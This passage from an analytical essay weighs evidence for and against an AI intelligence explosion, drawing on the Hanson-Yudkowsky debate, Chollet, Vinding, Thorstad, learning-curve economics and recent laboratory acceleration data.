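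The assumption that k stays the same is even less safe, because a laboratory that first hands work from people to AI gets a one-time gain. Suppose this transfer doubles the pace of research. If r is 0.8, growth then slows by 13% with each doubling of capability and returns to its old rate after five doublings. If r is 1.2, growth doubles again over those five doublings. In either case, the laboratory would report the same twofold acceleration in the year of the change.

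The existing record is too short and noisy to tell the growth models apart. Epoch AI compared several curves, including a hyperbola, which leads to a finite-time singularity. Three of its four measures of capability had clearly accelerated since 2023. A pair of straight lines fitted those three best overall, with a steeper line for reasoning models than for the rest. This looks more like a single change of method than a continuing feedback loop, but other curves that bend upwards fitted individual measures about as well.

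Ord's result implies that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a singularity, because whether growth has one depends on returns over the whole future course of A. Even rising growth rates are not a sign of one. A system that improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity.

An estimate of r above 1 would still be some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 some evidence against. The doubling at Anthropic is at least what proponents would expect to see early on, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A second doubling would be more informative if it came without a matching increase in computing or another new method devised by people. Ord also recommends that laboratories report their generation times for both pretraining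 and reinforcement learning. If those times stay at several months while benchmark scores climb faster, each generation is bringing a larger improvement. If they shrink as well, the laboratory is removing the limit that rules out the most extreme kind of growth.

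## Whether firms are a fair comparison for self-improving AI

The records of AI laboratories cover only a few years, while those of factories go back a century. The weight the factory records deserve depends on why firms' improvement slowed. If improvement gets harder regardless of who or what pursues it, self-improving AI should slow down too. If firms slowed because of something particular to people and organizations, self-improving AI might not slow down.

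*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden rise from near-powerlessness to overwhelming power.

### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering an investment in a company called UberTool. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another, so that A helps make a better B, B a better C, and C a better A. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself, use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would make this plan believable. He pointed out that cycles of tools improving tools are common but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human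 history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real example of self-improvement that Hanson knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson attributes this to the thousands of small insights that a useful tool needs, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

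He thought the same was true of minds, which he compared to cities. People pay a lot for land in New York because of how the city is organized, yet nobody understands that organization well enough to design a much better city from scratch. Cities work because people got many interdependent details right, so cities improve gradually. This is close to the model of McNerney and colleagues, in which progress slows when more parts have to change together.

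Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. Engelbart's tools helped people type and edit, but they couldn't change the brains that did the hard work of having ideas. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, a word processor that he expected to raise a writer's output by 20% would raise it by only 2%. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% rise in its own productivity speeds up the total by only 0.5%.

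Yudkowsky describes such cases with a number k, borrowed from nuclear physics, which is roughly how much further improvement each improvement leads to. One of his examples is a compiler (a program that translates other programs into code the computer can run) that optimizes itself. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the extra speed might let it find another 4%, then another 0.8%, and the total gain never exceeds 25%. The sum is the same as for a manufacturer whose lower costs raise sales, with k in place of the loop strength. When k is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

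Both explanations fit Engelbart's failure, so his case doesn't show which is right. They imply different outcomes if the tool itself could do the thinking. Yudkowsky proposed testing for a strong feedback loop by changing the input and seeing how much the output changes. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, the time chips take to double in power would rise only from about 18 months to 19. If the engineers were programs running on Intel's chips, chips 64 times as fast would make them work 64 times as fast.

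Hanson objected that this model leaves out what even the simplest growth models usually include. Yudkowsky did not offer it as a forecast, and it assumes that robots and sensors speed up along with the engineers. His guess about Intel is easier to believe, because chip research became less productive even as the engineers' computers got faster.

### Limits outside the mind

Later sceptics developed the idea that progress requires more than intelligence. In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that a brain's abilities depend on its body, surroundings and culture. He also argued that no single person could design an AI as intelligent as a human, so it takes a civilization. An AI that helped design its successor would be joining a long-running process of self-improvement.

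Chollet's main example was science, which produces better tools for doing science. The number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years and their computers improved exponentially, yet he thought physics had advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. He thought this was because each field gets harder as it advances, researchers find it harder to keep up with one another, and students need longer to learn what they must know.

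"About as much" is hard to measure, and chip density grew exponentially over part of the same period. But Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about science, and suspects that social factors reduce the average researcher's contribution about as fast as the number of researchers grows. If so, the record is mainly evidence that adding people has poor returns, and less about the effect of adding better minds. Two of Chollet's three causes, communication and training, could be much weaker for programs that can copy their knowledge.

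The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that people can do vastly more than they could 20,000 years ago, though their brains are no larger, because they have accumulated tools such as instruments, mines and power stations, as well as shared knowledge. He therefore sees human thinking as one bottleneck among many. An AI that surpassed it would still be limited by the others, and he expects growth to continue roughly along existing trends.

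Proponents of an explosion can draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. Human brains hardly changed while growth sped up, so better brains can't explain the speedup, but this also means the record contains no evidence of what happens when minds improve. The total amount of human thinking also grew, since the population rose enormously. Vinding's argument is stronger for industries such as mining and energy, where machines and materials clearly limit the pace, than for software research.

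Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes the most systematic case against the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives the example of a 1960 model that fitted past population growth but predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion.

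Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved less than one. He accepts that AI would handle large amounts of knowledge better than people do. But he calls the shortage of easy discoveries "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

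This seems right, but in the growth models, progress can speed up even as discoveries get harder, provided each gain adds enough to the AI's own research effort. Human teams' discoveries didn't automatically add to their research effort in this way, so their falling productivity is weaker evidence about AI than it looks.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Such a bottleneck would still allow a large acceleration, but would end it early unless the AI could also speed up the remaining tenth.

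### Which part of the learning curve would change

Proponents of an intelligence explosion list several ways software differs from a company's staff. Each difference would affect a particular term of the learning curve, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| What software can do | Term it would change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Run faster and in many copies | Growth of experience | Strong where a computer can supply the experience |
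| Give every copy what one copy learned | Spillover | Good, though few systems learn while in use |
| Keep its skills when people leave | Retention rate, ρ | Good for saved models, weaker across versions |
| Change how it learns | Learning exponent, b | Little |
| Replace its own design | Floor, m | Good, but people made most of the changes |

The most obvious difference is speed. AlphaGo Zero played as many games against itself in three days as a person playing 1,000 games a year would play in 4,900 years. But speed alone only makes the same progress happen sooner. Suppose a firm on an 80% curve has four years' experience and starts gaining experience 100 times as fast. Its cost falls by 65% in the first year but by only about 20% in the second, because it is again gaining experience at a constant rate. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to increase that rate further.

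Speed also helps less when the experience has to come from outside the computer, as when engineers run wafers through a chip factory. Copies that all practise the same task may also learn much the same thing. Yudkowsky expects an AI to avoid factory delays by improving its own code before it needs new chips. He illustrates the effect of delay with the first nuclear reactor, where each fission led to an average of 1.0006 more. About 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, and the reaction needed them to sustain itself, so it took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to reach 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI laboratory that needs months to train each new model is closer to the slow case, even if it can change the surrounding software within hours.

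Copies of a model can share nearly everything they learn, because a developer can install the same update in all of them. Makers of memory chips learned only about 0.3 times as much from each chip a rival made as from each of their own. If a firm had ten plants and each learned that much from the others' output, every plant would have 3.7 times the experience it could gain alone, compared with ten times if they shared everything. On an 80% curve, full sharing would make costs 27% lower than this partial sharing would, which is a large gain but a one-time one that leaves the curve's exponent unchanged.

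Retention is also a one-time advantage. A saved model keeps its abilities however many employees leave, whereas Lockheed appears to have lost about 39% of its experience each year. But training a neural network on new material often makes it worse at what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Its developers can go back to a saved version, but then they lose whatever it learned afterwards. Even perfect retention would only restore Wright's law. The hardware factory that Egelman and colleagues studied seemed to lose almost none of its experience, and its growth was not explosive.

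### Steeper curves and lower plateaus

A higher learning exponent would matter more in the long run, because its effect grows with experience. Forecasters who expect AI to run robot factories disagree about whether more intelligent producers would have one. Suppose an AI learns ten times as much as people do from each robot it builds. Wright's law becomes

c = a·(10x)^(−b) = a·10^(−b)·x^(−b)

On an 80% curve, this makes every robot 52% cheaper than it would otherwise be, but the learning rate stays at 20%. Some forecasters expect only this kind of gain.

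Others expect AI to have a steeper curve. If people follow an 80% curve and AI follows a 70% curve from the same starting cost, then after a thousand robots the AI would have learned as much as people would from 62,000, and after a million, as much as people would from 3.9 billion. The AI's advantage per robot would grow from 62-fold to 3,900-fold over that range, and would keep growing without limit.

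Proponents reply that such ratios do occur. Engineers who understand physics can build a working rope bridge on the first attempt, while people relying on trial and error might need a thousand failures first. Proponents also imagine a robot factory run by ten-year-olds, who would probably get stuck at a point where the robots barely worked or cost far too much, rather than follow the usual curve at a tenth of the speed.

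The example of the children is persuasive, but it supports a lower plateau more than a steeper curve. The two would be hard to tell apart for a while. If an AI gradually came to learn ten times as much from each robot while its output grew a thousandfold, its effective experience would grow ten-thousandfold. An 80% curve would look like a 74% curve, even though the exponent had not changed.

Muth's model helps to explain the disagreement, because its power law assumes that the searcher has no knowledge of where good methods are likely to be. Yudkowsky calls such knowledge "insight" and gives the example of calculus, which made many physics problems easier at once.

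There is little sign so far that AI systems raise their own exponents in this way. Even when a self-play generator learned to write better training programs, its learner still followed a power law. Better designs have raised the ceilings of AI systems, but people found most of those designs. According to Yudkowsky, for example, Deep Blue had an Elo rating of about 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations a second. A later chess program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power because its programmers had found better algorithms.

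Yudkowsky also argues that human ability is not a natural ceiling, because human thinking has visible flaws that an AI could correct. Hanson answered that you can notice a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Yudkowsky is probably right that better minds are possible, but that doesn't tell us how much work it takes to find each improvement.

### What the absence of explosions can show

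No firm has ever undergone runaway self-improvement, but this is weak evidence about AI if no firm had the feature that is supposed to cause it. Firms can't redesign their employees' brains, so people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt one would both have predicted that firms wouldn't improve this way. We therefore can't use the history of firms to decide who is right about a system that redesigns its own mind.

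The sample of 51 products studied by Lafond and colleagues is narrow even for ordinary firms. If it were random and none of the products exploded, up to about 6% of all such products could still be explosive, at 95% confidence. The sample wasn't random. It was biased towards products that got cheaper, which makes learning look more reliable than it is, so correcting for the bias would hardly strengthen the case for an explosion.

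More importantly, the cost of a single product can't show whether a firm got better at inventing. A better test is whether each new product improves faster than the last, and the evidence on this gives the sceptics some support. The car plant's later launches showed no faster learning, memory chip makers mostly had to start learning again with each generation, and chip research became less productive. But all of these improvements depended mainly on human minds.

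AI systems that could rewrite their own methods would be a fairer test. One of the earliest was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It solved problems using rules of thumb and could change those rules, including the rules for inventing new ones. It designed a winning fleet for a war game called Traveller, but then it stopped improving itself, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thinks it was too unintelligent to keep improving. Lenat concluded that it needed more knowledge, which Hanson found plausible. On either view, a weak program would probably have stalled, so EURISKO provides little evidence against an intelligence explosion.

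In 2008, Yudkowsky made the more testable prediction that once improvement feeds back on itself strongly, it should either stall or explode, since steady progress would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. The gradual acceleration at Anthropic fits neither outcome, but people there still do much of the research, so AI is not yet improving itself in the way he described.

Hanson's case also rests on the broader history of growth. He points out that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but only three events greatly and lastingly raised the overall growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He accepts that AI's ability to redesign minds would be a new factor, but argues that most new factors don't have such large effects, so we should start out doubtful about this one. This seems a reasonable starting point, but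 it should count for less if there are specific reasons to think the new factor acts directly on the ability to improve.

Hanson accepts that AI could speed up growth enormously. Yudkowsky reports him predicting that the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, could start doubling every one to twelve months. They disagreed mainly about whether a single project could race ahead of everyone else. Hanson put the chance of a hand-coded AI suddenly doing so at under 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. Engelbart's failure is better evidence about whether one project can race ahead than about whether AI as a whole will improve faster and faster.

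### Other reference classes

Firms are one of many possible comparisons. Yudkowsky prefers human evolution, in which he sees no sign that each improvement in intelligence took much longer than the last. Hanson attributes humans' success over chimpanzees mainly to culture and language, which let people accumulate one another's discoveries. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated Moore's law. One online commentator put predictions of an intelligence explosion in the same class as beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison that favours its view.

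Forecasts based on past cases are often more accurate than those based on detailed reasoning. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's plans. But this year's shopping is very similar to last year's. For less similar cases, Yudkowsky cites the economist Robert Lucas's critique of forecasts based on past trends. In the 1970s, the old relation between inflation and unemployment broke down after the American central bank changed its policy, because employers and workers adjusted their expectations. A learning curve could similarly become unreliable if the minds that produced it changed.

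Hanson replied that theories about unseen causes are easy to invent, so he would rather rely on concepts that economists have already tested. He has a point, because Yudkowsky's k is very hard to measure in advance. Both concerns favour comparisons where the disputed cause is present and researchers can measure the results. Today's AI laboratories come closest, since they are firms whose products already do part of the research. We would learn more about self-improving AI from a few more years of their records than from many more years of data on aircraft production.
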